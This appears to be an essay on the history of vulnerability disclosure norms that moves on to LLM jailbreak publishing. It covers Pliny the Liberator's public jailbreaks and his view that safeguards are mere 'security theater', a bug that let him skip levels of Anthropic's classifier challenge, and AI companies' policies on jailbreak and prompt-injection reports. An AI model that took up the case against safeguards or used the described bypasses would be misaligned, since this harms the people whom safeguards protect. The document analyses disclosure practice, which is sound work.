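By then Christey and Wysopal had withdrawn the draft from the IETF. *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water* (McWilliams, 2002) reported that they did so on 18 March, after reviewers objected that the draft did not deal with technical protocols. Christey saw no way to reach consensus on that point, whatever the merits of the text. Some researchers had objected to having a disclosure standard at all. Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian security consultant, thought vendors would use one to call finders irresponsible and distract attention from their own faulty software.

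Without a common standard, companies wrote their own rules, some of which suited their business. Shepherd describes how the security firm Internet Security Systems (ISS) was criticized in 2002 over its handling of flaws in three widely used products. ISS had notified the vendors each time, but one set of patches was slow to appear, another was faulty, and the third came only after the flaw was public. ISS responded with a written policy of telling its paying subscribers about a new flaw one day after telling the vendor. Subscribers would not get the technical details, but Shepherd pointed out that an attacker could buy a subscription and learn where to look.

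### Microsoft drops the word "responsible"

By 2010 most vendors favoured "responsible disclosure", which usually meant telling only the vendor about a flaw until a patch was ready. That June, the Google researcher Tavis Ormandy found a flaw in the help system of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. An attacker could use it to run code on the computer of anyone who clicked a malicious link. Ormandy had published a flaw in Java that spring, and Sun had quickly fixed it.

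Help Net Security's *0-day Windows flaw published by Google researcher* (2010) quotes Microsoft's complaint that the report was made public on 9 June, less than four days after the company received it on 5 June. According to Threatpost's *MS Patch Tuesday*, the researcher, Ormandy, claimed that he had spent five days negotiating for a fix within 60 days and published only when Microsoft would not confirm one. Microsoft replied that it had never refused, and that it had told him on Monday, 7 June, that it could not discuss a date until the end of the week.

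Microsoft released the fix 33 days after publication, much faster than its average for Windows flaws, and supporters of full disclosure took this as a victory. Microsoft said it had been aiming for August but hurried because attackers were using the flaw against Windows XP customers. Publication probably brought the patch forward by some weeks, but partly because it led to attacks on the customers the patch was meant to protect.

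On 20 July, Ormandy and six colleagues set out a general rule in Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010). They complained that vendors were using "responsible" disclosure to put off fixes, sometimes for years, while attackers found the same flaws. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a truly critical flaw in widely used software, and less if attackers already knew of it. If a vendor missed the deadline, Google would support researchers who published an analysis along with any workarounds. Google expected to be held to the same standard.

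Some readers of the post doubted that publication would help ordinary users. One wrote that most home users do not read security mailing lists and that companies often need to test a change before making it. Another pointed out that equipment in critical infrastructure may need recertification after any change, which can take far longer than 60 days. In September, Google clarified that the deadline was the longest users should have to wait before learning enough to protect themselves, for instance by switching off the affected service. Google said it was not a punishment for slow vendors.

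Microsoft announced its change from "responsible" to "coordinated" disclosure on 22 July. In *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris, who worked on Microsoft's relations with researchers, said the new name came from a conversation with Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation. She also quoted Wysopal, who had recently called the old word "too loaded".

The policy's name changed more than its terms. Microsoft still asked finders to report flaws privately, either to the vendor or through a coordinator, and to try to agree on a timetable. Microsoft would give them status updates and target dates. If a vendor did not respond at all, finders were first to try publishing an advisory with limited details and no exploit. The main addition was that if attackers began using a flaw, the finder and vendor could publish details before the patch was ready, with priority for companies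 that make protective software. Microsoft also promised to follow the policy when its own staff found flaws in other companies' products.

Microsoft's policy still set no deadline. The company argued that testing takes time, since an update that failed in even 1 percent of tests could affect millions of customers. Mike Reavey, who ran its response centre, conceded in Computerworld New Zealand's *Drop responsible from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* that the policy "isn't a drastic departure at all". But Microsoft explicitly invited supporters of full disclosure to contact it before they published.

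An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, followed in 2014. Its drafters had first called it "Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure", but by 2010 they too had dropped "Responsible". According to Duo, the standard, to which Microsoft contributed, advises vendors on how to receive reports, distribute information about remedies and decide what that information should include. Vendors by then had less reason to object to this guidance than finders had to object to the 2002 draft. Guninski's complaint does not apply to the standard, because it leaves finders to set their own rules.

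### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero, formed in 2014, made the fixed deadline famous. According to Google Project Zero (2019), Google's researchers had tried what it calls "coordinated" disclosure, in which the vendor chooses the date, for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came, so the team gave every vendor 90 days. Most people would now call a 90-day deadline coordinated disclosure as well.

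The rule soon caused a dispute. In early 2015, Google released details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to patch it. Project Zero has since adjusted the policy several times.

| Date | Change to the 90-day rule |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | Up to 14 extra days if the vendor commits to a fix within them |
| 2020 | A full 90 days by default, even if the fix arrives early |
| 2021 | Details appear 30 days after a fix, if the fix arrives within 90 days |
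| July 2025 | A public notice within a week of each report, giving the vendor, product and deadline |

These changes addressed problems that a vendor deadline alone does not solve. Before 2020, Project Zero could publish as soon as a patch was out, so vendors that patched quickly got less time before the details appeared. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* reported that the team now also wanted thorough patches and wider installation. The 2021 revision, covered in ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*, gave businesses an extra month to install a patch before the details were published.

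Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that customers have time to install it. For example, if the vendor fixes the flaw on day 47, the details appear on day 77. If the vendor has no fix on day 90 and none due within the next two weeks, Project Zero publishes the details that day. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has only seven days, with a possible extension of three.

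The weekly notices deal with a later delay. Many products contain software from other companies, and the makers of those products may take a long time to pass on a fix that already exists. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, calls this the "upstream patch gap". Announcing that a report exists lets those makers prepare, and Project Zero argues that a product's name alone is of little use to attackers.

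By Project Zero's count, vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of 2,131 reported flaws in time as of 29 July 2025. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the two-week grace period began in February 2015, vendors fixed 96.9 percent in time: 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. The remaining 60 became public without a patch.

Vendors seem to have missed the 90-day mark almost as often after 2015 as before. In the earlier period, by subtraction, 35 of 204 flaws (about 17 percent) became public without a patch, and about 15 percent of the later reports missed the original 90 days. The grace period matters because most of the late fixes needed only a few more days. Project Zero has granted longer extensions in only ten of about 2,100 cases. The longest was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

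The 90-day rule was still in use in late 2026. On 3 November, Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, had 57 closed reports from that year. The median time to a fix was 42 days, and three fixes took more than 90. Another six flaws were still unfixed after their deadlines had passed, five of them in Google's own Android system or Pixel phones.

Project Zero disputes the old objection that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It says its reports usually cover only one link in the chain of flaws an attacker would need, and that anyone able to build the rest could probably find another way in. It also thinks patches usually arrive soon after a missed deadline. The argument about chains is reasonable for phones and browsers, where an attack often takes several steps, but weaker for a flaw that gives an attacker control on its own.

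### Why vendors changed

Christey defended his draft's 30-day limit in 2002 by pointing out how little anyone knew about the alternatives. He doubted there were good statistics on how long vendors really took to fix flaws in either open or closed source software.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate how disclosure changed the chance that a vendor with an unpatched flaw would release a patch at any given moment. Disclosure raised that chance nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Disclosure was not random, so some of the effect may come from which flaws became public early. But the result is much better evidence that disclosure speeds up patching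 than the anecdotes people had traded on Bugtraq.

Project Zero's experience supports the same conclusion. One vendor's response became 40 percent faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Google chose these examples and did not name the vendors, and it admits that some vendors may prioritize flaws reported by Project Zero over those reported without a deadline. An individual finder with the same 90-day policy might therefore get a slower response than Google does.

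Ruohonen, Hyrynsalmi and Leppänen concluded in *A Mixed Methods Probe into the Direct Disclosure of Software Vulnerabilities* that vendors' reluctance to deal with finders persisted through the 2000s and into the early 2010s. They selected 4,867 entries containing the words "disclose" or "contact" from a public database of exploits, read each one, and recorded, where possible, when the finder contacted the vendor, when the vendor replied and when a patch appeared. In one log from 2011, the software company CyberLink replied to a report on the day it arrived, but an update a month later did not stop the exploit, and the finder published after another month without an answer.

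The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because it includes only cases in which somebody published an exploit, and the finders supplied the dates. Some finders were pleasantly surprised by how fast vendors replied. Still, the many complaints make it hard to believe that vendors had resolved the problem by 2002, when Bill Gates made security Microsoft's highest priority.

The worms are the main alternative to publication as an explanation. They caused enormous losses, and customers blamed the companies whose products the worms had exploited. The problem continued after Gates's announcement, with Slammer striking in January 2003. This pressure probably did a lot to persuade executives to pay for security work, but it cannot explain the first deadlines, because RFPolicy and CERT/CC's 45-day rule both date from 2000. The worms also exploited flaws that already had patches, so they showed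 most directly that vendors needed better ways to deliver patches. Windows had introduced automatic updates in 2000, but users had to switch them on.

Culp cited the same worms as a reason not to publish exploits. The worms therefore strengthened both the case for fixing software and the case for keeping finders quiet, and coordinated disclosure gave each side part of what it wanted.

*Wearing Many Hats*, part of Goerzen and Coleman's history of the hacker scene, puts more weight on hackers becoming a recognised profession. The documents partly support this. Wysopal, a former member of L0pht, helped with the first version of RFPolicy, co-wrote the 2002 draft, and reviewed Microsoft's 2010 announcement as chief technology officer of a security company. The other reviewers included Dan Kaminsky, Christey and staff from CERT/CC, Cisco and Intel. By then, people who had argued on mailing lists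 ten years earlier were colleagues and clients of the companies they had criticised.

The movement of hackers into the industry helps explain how finders and vendors came to share a vocabulary and why vendors trusted finders enough to negotiate. It doesn't explain as well why patches became faster. Google's researchers were well-paid professionals with good contacts, yet by their account they waited more than six months for many fixes until they set deadlines. The best explanation for the faster patches seems to be exposure, or a credible threat of it. Hackers who had joined the industry did much to turn that threat into a procedure both sides could accept.

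### Embargoes under strain in 2026

An embargo depends on few people knowing about a flaw and keeping it quiet, which was never certain. In 2008, details of the flaw Kaminsky had found in the internet's address system leaked onto a blog about two weeks after vendors released their fixes, before he could present them himself. In 2009, someone on a technical mailing list revealed a flaw in the internet's main encryption protocol that several vendors were still secretly working to fix, and an exploit against Twitter appeared within days. In 2012, code for attacking Windows leaked from a Microsoft programme that gave security companies early warning of flaws.

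AI has made embargoes harder to keep, because more people can now find flaws and they report far more of them. On 28 April 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, asked members of the oss-security mailing list whether embargoes were still worthwhile. He described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using large language models. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a model had found, and to handle all such reports in public.

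Stanley worried that other people might give the same code to the same model and get the same result. Maintainers were also using public AI services to write fixes and advisories, and he worried that the companies running these services might train future models on the text, and that those models could then reveal the flaw to other users.

Dahlman (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that the second danger, a leak through training, would not matter much during an ordinary embargo because training takes too long. Members of the list could keep a flaw private for at most 14 days, and even 90 days was probably too short for such a leak to be the main concern. He thought the chance of rediscovery depended partly on the cost of the search. A flaw found with a small model on a desktop computer is easy to find again, but one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of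 computing to find may not be.

Dahlman also argued that maintainers would not save work by abandoning embargoes. AI had made flaws easier to find and report, but not equally easy to fix. Publishing every report immediately would interrupt the same overworked people more often, and Dahlman thought only urgent flaws should get emergency treatment.

Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, answered the next day that his projects were already struggling. They limited embargoes to 90 days, but the volume of reports was causing accidental breaches before fixes were ready or software distributors had enough warning. Many developers depended on AI tools and resisted being told not to use them on secret flaws. If reports were public from the start, the whole community could help, rather than leaving the work to a few exhausted coordinators.

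He also passed on objections from colleagues. They pointed out that some business contracts with AI companies promise not to train on customers' text. They estimated that new data takes around six months to reach a public model, and said that finding flaws with these models is still slow and expensive. Stanley kept the embargoes but planned to continue reminding colleagues to avoid them unless necessary. He and Dahlman agreed that there were too few people to fix flaws, and disagreed mainly about whether opening the reports to everyone would ease the shortage or add to the interruptions.

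AI companies that find flaws in other people's software also have to decide when to disclose them. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timetable. A security engineer checks each finding from an automated system before OpenAI reports it privately, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's or maintainer's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, the recipient cannot be reached, or the recipient has not acted with appropriate diligence. OpenAI expects to change the policy substantially as security testing becomes more automated.

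OpenAI decides for itself when a vendor has been too slow, which is closer to Microsoft's approach in 2010 than to Project Zero's. A flexible date may be easier for a volunteer maintainer who receives dozens of reports at once. But it loses the main advantage of a fixed deadline, which is that a vendor knows in advance when the flaw will be made public, even if it hasn't been fixed.

Vendors can also lose a finder's cooperation through their own conduct. In 2026 an independent researcher published six vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Rich Barton-Cooper, of the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the nonprofit FAR.AI, cite the case in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) as an example of what happens when vendors go too far with legal threats or break good-faith commitments. They mention it in passing, to support their own proposals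 for AI companies, so it is weak evidence about who was at fault. But it does show that a finder with a grievance could still bypass coordinated disclosure sixteen years after Microsoft gave the practice that name.

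## How jailbreakers publish, and why

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users began posting jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit, often as screenshots. Bugtraq had grown out of dissatisfaction with private reporting, but people who jailbroke ChatGPT published without any such history with AI companies. Inie, Stray and Derczynski noted in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) that public examples of failures appeared within hours whenever a major company released a new model.

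### Interviews with early jailbreakers

Inie and her colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023. They started with the most active posters and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and somebody who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers used grounded theory, which builds an account of an activity from what participants say about it, so they give few numbers and do not test a hypothesis.

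Most interviewees attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said one. For some, publishing was part of the fun. A former improvisational comedian enjoyed posting results and answering replies. Another asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. Others had professional reasons. Some worked on company red teams, and one hoped someone would hire them for this kind of work.

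Many interviewees also worried about harm and saw publication as a way to reduce it. One wanted people to see how easily the models failed, so they would not believe that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had the technology under control. Another publicised prompt injection because it had no fix, and programmers needed to know that some applications were unsafe to build. This is a familiar argument for full disclosure, since people can avoid a risk they know about. But several interviewees doubted that the outputs with the most press attention, such as offensive language, were the most harmful. Anyone who thinks a jailbreak's output is harmless has little reason to warn the developer before posting it.

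The group did have a norm about credit. Interviewees refused to take credit for other people's prompts, and one corrected the researchers for assuming that the examples in a blog post were the interviewee's own. There seems to have been no similar norm about warning the developer. Only one interviewee recalled being criticized for posting jailbreaks, and only once, when a reader complained that the publicity was turning jailbreaking into a new passion. "Responsible disclosure" is among the 265 tags that Inie and colleagues applied to the interviews, but they report no finding about it.

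The sample was bound to over-represent people who publish, because the researchers looked for people who posted openly. They would probably have missed anyone who reported jailbreaks privately or kept them for later use. The researchers also acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The models of early 2023 were much weaker than current ones, so the help a user got from a jailbreak was less dangerous.

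One interviewee put this circle at no more than a dozen active people on Twitter, but jailbreaking has since spread well beyond it. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a count of 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Many people who jailbreak a chatbot have no interest in the technique. In a survey of chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 129 participants had done it to explore what the chatbot could do, 121 for entertainment and 120 to get specific information. One was writing a book and needed a gory scene. Another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a request and wrote, "I was doing nothing wrong". People like these may not realise they have found anything worth reporting.

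### Pliny the Liberator

The best-known hobbyist calls himself Pliny the Liberator or Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 am Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 pm, according to VentureBeat, Pliny posted a prompt on X that got past the model's restrictions, and anyone could paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it. Pliny disputed that developers ever really block his prompts, telling VentureBeat that whenever somebody claimed one had stopped working, he could revive it by retrying a few times or changing a couple of words.

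Pliny usually publishes his prompts in full, though he withheld at least one in 2026. He keeps many in a public collection called Libertas. He also started BASI, a server on the chat platform Discord, with a few friends from Twitter who set each other red-teaming challenges. By December 2025 it had about 40,000 members, though some may only read. A smaller collective, BT6, had 28 members, whom it vetted for skill and integrity.

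Some of Pliny's reasons are personal. He told VentureBeat that he intensely dislikes being told he can't do something, and that a new jailbreak feels like a victory over a company's researchers and resources. He also makes a political argument in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast interview with him and John V, another BT6 leader. Pliny expects people to think more and more with the help of AI models, so he sees restrictions on the models as restrictions on people's minds. For him, jailbreaking is about freedom of information and freedom of speech.

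Pliny's practical argument is that safeguards do not make the public safer. He says an experienced attacker who meets a refusal will quickly switch to another model, while ordinary users are left with a less capable and less creative one. He grants that safeguards help a company with publicity and business customers. Latent Space summarizes his view as "security theater", meaning that safeguards are mostly for show.

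The argument works best when a less restricted model can do the same job. If the restricted model is much better than the alternatives, an attacker who switches has to use a less capable model. Pliny is also thinking of skilled attackers, but a prompt posted on X helps people who could not have found a jailbreak themselves.

Pliny's aims also differ from those of most people on Bugtraq, who published flaws because they wanted vendors to fix them. He told VentureBeat that red-teaming is the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities and patching them, but he also called guardrails "relatively fruitless endeavors" and said it would probably be better to remove the models' "chains". He would think a developer was making a mistake if it strengthened its safeguards in response to one of his jailbreaks.

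Pliny treats ordinary security flaws differently, working much like a conventional security consultant. He said that in paid work, he and his colleagues look for problems such as an AI agent that could leak somebody's credit card number. They recommend fixing the surrounding software before trying to retrain the model, and they try to avoid jobs that would make a model more restrictive.

John V argued that public posts can also warn developers. He said Pliny had described a way of using AI agents in attacks about eleven months before Anthropic reported that attackers had used it, and he criticised the company for reacting only afterwards. His complaint is fair if Anthropic missed the warning. But attackers could read the post too, so the example doesn't show that publishing was safer than reporting privately.

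### The dispute over Anthropic's challenge data

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic was looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would work on all eight levels.

Pliny said he got about halfway with a modified version of an old prompt. Then, he said, the page failed to show him a new question, and he reached the end by resubmitting his previous answer. He explained this on Twitter and posted a video. VentureBeat also reported the bug, which let Pliny and others advance without jailbreaking the model. Anthropic fixed it and announced that nobody had won yet, and Pliny was back at the first level.

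Pliny saw no reason to start again for nothing, and asked whether Anthropic would publish the data it was collecting from unpaid participants. On 4 February, the second day of the challenge, he posted a public notice about it, which TestingCatalog reproduces. Anthropic then offered prize money, but Pliny refused to take part unless the company released the data. He says it never did.

Others carried on, and The Decoder reported that somebody passed all eight levels within six days, after participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge in total. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and four teams eventually shared $55,000. One of the four had found a universal jailbreak. Pliny could fairly point out that the safeguards failed, but beating them took hundreds of people several days, which is hard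 to reconcile with the idea that they were only for show.

Pliny had a reasonable case for releasing the data, because the participants had done useful work and other researchers could have learned from the results. But the data included working methods for getting a model to answer questions about weapons, which is an obvious reason to keep at least some of it private. HackerOne described the successful methods only in general terms. In the podcast, Pliny said that companies could release such data after a delay, which would amount to an embargo. He gave OpenAI no embargo when he jailbroke GPT-4o on the day of its launch.

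Pliny has had more success with smaller partners. He requires any partnership with BASI to make everything public, and the organisers of HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition, accepted that condition when they ran a set of challenges with him. John V said in the interview that BT6 will accept a confidentiality clause if that is the only way to test the newest systems ("We're open source up until we can't be"), although Latent Space describes the group as refusing any job whose data it cannot publish.

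### Notice to developers in academic papers

Academics adopted some disclosure customs from software security early. Zou and colleagues notified developers before publishing their 2023 paper on automatically generated jailbreaks. That year, Nasr and colleagues waited 90 days before publishing a way to extract a model's training data. Later papers often include a short statement about notifying developers, usually under the heading "responsible disclosure".

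Disclosure statements in jailbreak papers vary a great deal. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the team behind JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks and defences, shared its material and results with leading AI companies before publishing. For *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026), the researchers sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026. They were still discussing the findings with the companies when they submitted the paper, yet it came with a database of prompt templates so that others could reproduce the attack.

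Other researchers withhold more. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) contacted the affected companies and kept the full transcripts in an archive open only to those companies and to peer reviewers under confidentiality. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes reports to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in April and May 2026. It withholds its findings "for now" to give the companies time, and gives no release date.

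*ADVERSA* (2026) jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without notifying any of them, because the general approaches were already public and the work had revealed no new technical vulnerability. It nevertheless withheld the exact prompts as too risky to publish. Not sharing them with the three developers is a little odd, because the developers were best placed to use them to improve their safeguards.

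When hobbyists publish jailbreaks, academics can become less cautious about publishing them too. *Blind Compliance* (2026) analyses a jailbreak, reproduces the prompt and names its creator, who publicly takes credit for it and describes his work as jailbreaking research. The paper argues that jailbreaks already circulate freely in jailbreaking communities, so publishing it was more likely to help security researchers than to spread the attack. This is probably right for a well-known prompt, but it means one person who posts a prompt can effectively decide for everyone who writes about it later whether it should be public.

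Academics have set clearer publication dates for flaws that resemble ordinary software vulnerabilities. Nasr and colleagues had found a data leak, which is a traditional breach of confidentiality. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which gathers information from by-products of a system's operation, such as the timing of its messages. The researchers notified 28 companies in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. By then OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had introduced fixes, while some others had declined to act or never replied. In the 2025 and 2026 jailbreak papers described above, the statements that report private notice give no agreed publication date.

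It is hard to say how common advance notice is, because the available counts do not cover jailbreak papers specifically. For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology. None reported giving the maker advance notice, and 41 did not discuss ethics at all. Some researchers may have given notice without mentioning it. Many attacked models they had trained themselves, or older models such as Google's BERT, for which a warning would have mattered less. The search terms did not include "jailbreak", and the sample left out preprints, including the one by Zou and colleagues.

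A second count suggests that researchers treat software vulnerabilities and bypassed safeguards differently. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito searched in June 2026 for papers on AI agents that carry out hacking attacks, and assessed 54 of them. Researchers in nine of the papers had intentionally bypassed a model's safeguards to make their agent work, and none reported telling the model's developer. Only one paper revealed a new software vulnerability, and that team reported it to the vendor. One case proves little, but it fits a pattern in which researchers see software bugs as something to report and jailbreaks as tools for their work.

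Disclosure also faces practical obstacles. Lent and colleagues point out that a developer often cannot fix a model by changing a line of code and may have to retrain it at great expense. Some openly available models have no active maintainer to contact. Researchers also like to test an attack on as many models as possible, and must then correspond personally with each organisation to report it. Lent and colleagues still recommend contacting the makers 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. They also want researchers to release their code where appropriate, because defenders have less time than attackers to rebuild an attack from a description.

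Academic conferences can enforce disclosure norms by rejecting papers, a means of enforcement that hobbyist publishing lacks. By 2026, according to Happe and Cito, six leading security conferences reserved the right to reject papers over ethics, and four of them asked for coordinated disclosure when authors found a vulnerability. It is less clear whether the disclosure rule covers jailbreaks, since an author could argue, as *ADVERSA* did, that a familiar way of getting past safeguards is not a new vulnerability.

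### Publicity for security firms

Security firms often have to keep client work confidential, so a jailbreak of a famous model that nobody hired them to test may be one of the few results they can advertise. They also have good reason to publish quickly. Interest in a model's weaknesses is high when the model is new, and hobbyists will probably post their own jailbreaks within hours. Inie and colleagues' interviewees saw developers block approaches from week to week, so a firm that waited 90 days might be advertising a jailbreak that no longer worked.

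Investors can add to the pressure. Alessio, a co-host of the Latent Space podcast who has invested in security companies, said that start-ups with venture capital need to do whatever gets them to the next round of funding. He thinks this often conflicts with work that matters to the security community. He was describing the security business in general, but a widely reported jailbreak is easy to show investors as an achievement.

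Firms also benefit from what hobbyists publish. John V said several AI security start-ups "actively scrape" the BASI server to build their products. The hobbyists get little in return beyond reputation, though that can lead to work. Pliny was doing paid red-teaming by 2024. One BT6 member came from Pangea, a start-up that the security company CrowdStrike bought.

A firm can get publicity without rushing to publish or releasing prompts. HackerOne published its account of Anthropic's challenge the month after the challenge ended, with the number of participants, the prize money and a quotation from one participant. But HackerOne had helped to run the challenge, so no competitor was likely to publish the same results first. When a firm finds a jailbreak on its own, a competitor may find it too and publish first.

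### How the rewards compare with Bugtraq's

BASI is about as large as Bugtraq was in early 2000. On both, a good post impressed people whose opinion the author valued and could lead to a job. Some BT6 members now work in AI security, much as L0pht's members joined @stake. Academics can earn citations for a new attack, and probably earn more if they release enough material for others to reproduce it.

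Bugtraq had a different audience, however. Many of its readers ran the affected systems or worked for the vendors, so they could test a claim and argue about it. On X, almost anyone can enjoy a screenshot of a chatbot breaking its rules. The site also shows immediately how many people have liked a post, and a funny or shocking jailbreak may attract more followers than a dangerous one that takes specialist knowledge to appreciate. Followers therefore reward researchers for being entertaining and fast, with little regard for whether they warned anybody.

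Published jailbreaks are also easier to reuse than software exploits. Even the script kiddies who took exploits from Bugtraq had to get the program working and find a vulnerable machine, whereas a jailbreak is usually ordinary text that a user can paste into a chatbot. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees challenged friends and family to try jailbreaking as a game. The immediate result is usually less serious, because the user gets an answer from a model rather than control of someone else's computer. But far more people can use a jailbreak, and for the most dangerous requests, the answer itself is the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent.

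Many people who post jailbreaks don't think of themselves as security researchers. When Inie and her colleagues asked interviewees what they called the activity, six said "prompt engineering", four "red teaming" and only two "jailbreaking". Others suggested "alchemy" or "spellcasting". Bugtraq's members argued fiercely about how long to wait for a vendor before publishing, but they knew the subject was security. Somebody who posts a jailbreak as a joke or as art may never have heard of coordinated disclosure and has no professional reputation to lose by ignoring it.

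## Which reports AI developers accept and which they leave unanswered

Early jailbreakers mostly published without first trying to report privately, so their experience cannot show whether AI companies ignore reports as software vendors once did. The companies' written rules and the experience of researchers who did contact them are better evidence.

### A study of 264 AI companies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities, drawn from the research firm Gartner's lists for nine product categories. To find a way to report flaws to each company, they checked bug bounty platforms, search engines and the standard file that websites use for security contacts, and then the company's own site.

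Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies they studied, or 36 percent. Another 21 companies offered only an email address or similar contact. About 16 percent had a policy for receiving reports but paid nothing, and 40 percent ran a bug bounty. Companies that make AI models were the least likely to lack a channel, at 8 percent, compared with 68 percent of data science and machine learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that outsiders may find those platforms harder to attack, and that many AI companies are young and put growth before security procedures.

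Only 48 companies (18 percent) mentioned AI-related problems in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same random sample of 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One researcher then labelled the rest. The researchers also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of problem.

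| Type of problem | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Companies readily accepted reports of attacks on their customers' data or their own property, but were much less willing to accept reports that a model had produced output it should not have. Only three of the 264 companies explicitly accepted jailbreak reports. The acceptance rate for these reports is based on only 11 mentions, so one company changing its policy would move it by nine percentage points.

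Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three postures:

- **Proactive (46 companies):** These companies told finders how to report AI problems. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encouraged such reports. Another 29 simply added AI products or flaws to their existing rules. The remaining eight, including OpenAI, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.
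- **Silent (115 companies):** These had some way to report flaws but did not mention AI. They may still accept AI reports. The maker of Cursor, a coding tool, had repaired a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not cover such flaws.
- **Restrictive (103 companies):** This group consists of the 96 with no channel and seven that explicitly refused AI reports.

The last label makes the group sound more hostile than it probably is, because most of its members had no published policy at all. A proactive company could still exclude jailbreaks, as Google did, even though it was among the nine most encouraging companies.

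The researchers also used archived pages to trace changes in the policies, and found 205 relating to AI between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor declared its AI product off limits. Such changes were rare until 2023, when seven companies made them, followed by at least 20 in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Most of the 2024 updates brought AI flaws into scope or clarified which ones counted. Some of the early dates are doubtful. For example, the researchers date the software company Asana's acceptance of "prompt injection" reports to 2020, two years before the term came into use.

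Policies generally lagged behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Google and Microsoft did not say they would accept reports of such attacks until 2023. The delay was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which people discussed widely after ChatGPT's release.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in the sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 percent of the incidents, but only 5 percent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because the incident database relies heavily on press coverage, and the press is more likely to report an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired security flaw.

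Piao and colleagues found that 65 percent of the policies that mentioned AI gave a response time, compared with 31 percent of those that did not. The study's main limitation is that it covers written rules, which may not match what companies did with the reports they received. The researchers also could not see the terms of the private bounty programmes that ten of the companies ran, and Gartner's lists leave out many small firms that build on other companies' models. Piao and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 for that year's USENIX Security conference, but some of the largest developers have changed their rules since.

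### What the largest developers accept in 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Under the rules in OpenAI (2026), the program accepts prompt injection that hijacks another person's AI agent if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Most jailbreaks do not fit this exception well, because they usually put people other than the user at risk and the remedy may be gradual. For the most dangerous kinds of content, such as help with biological weapons, OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns that researchers must apply to join.

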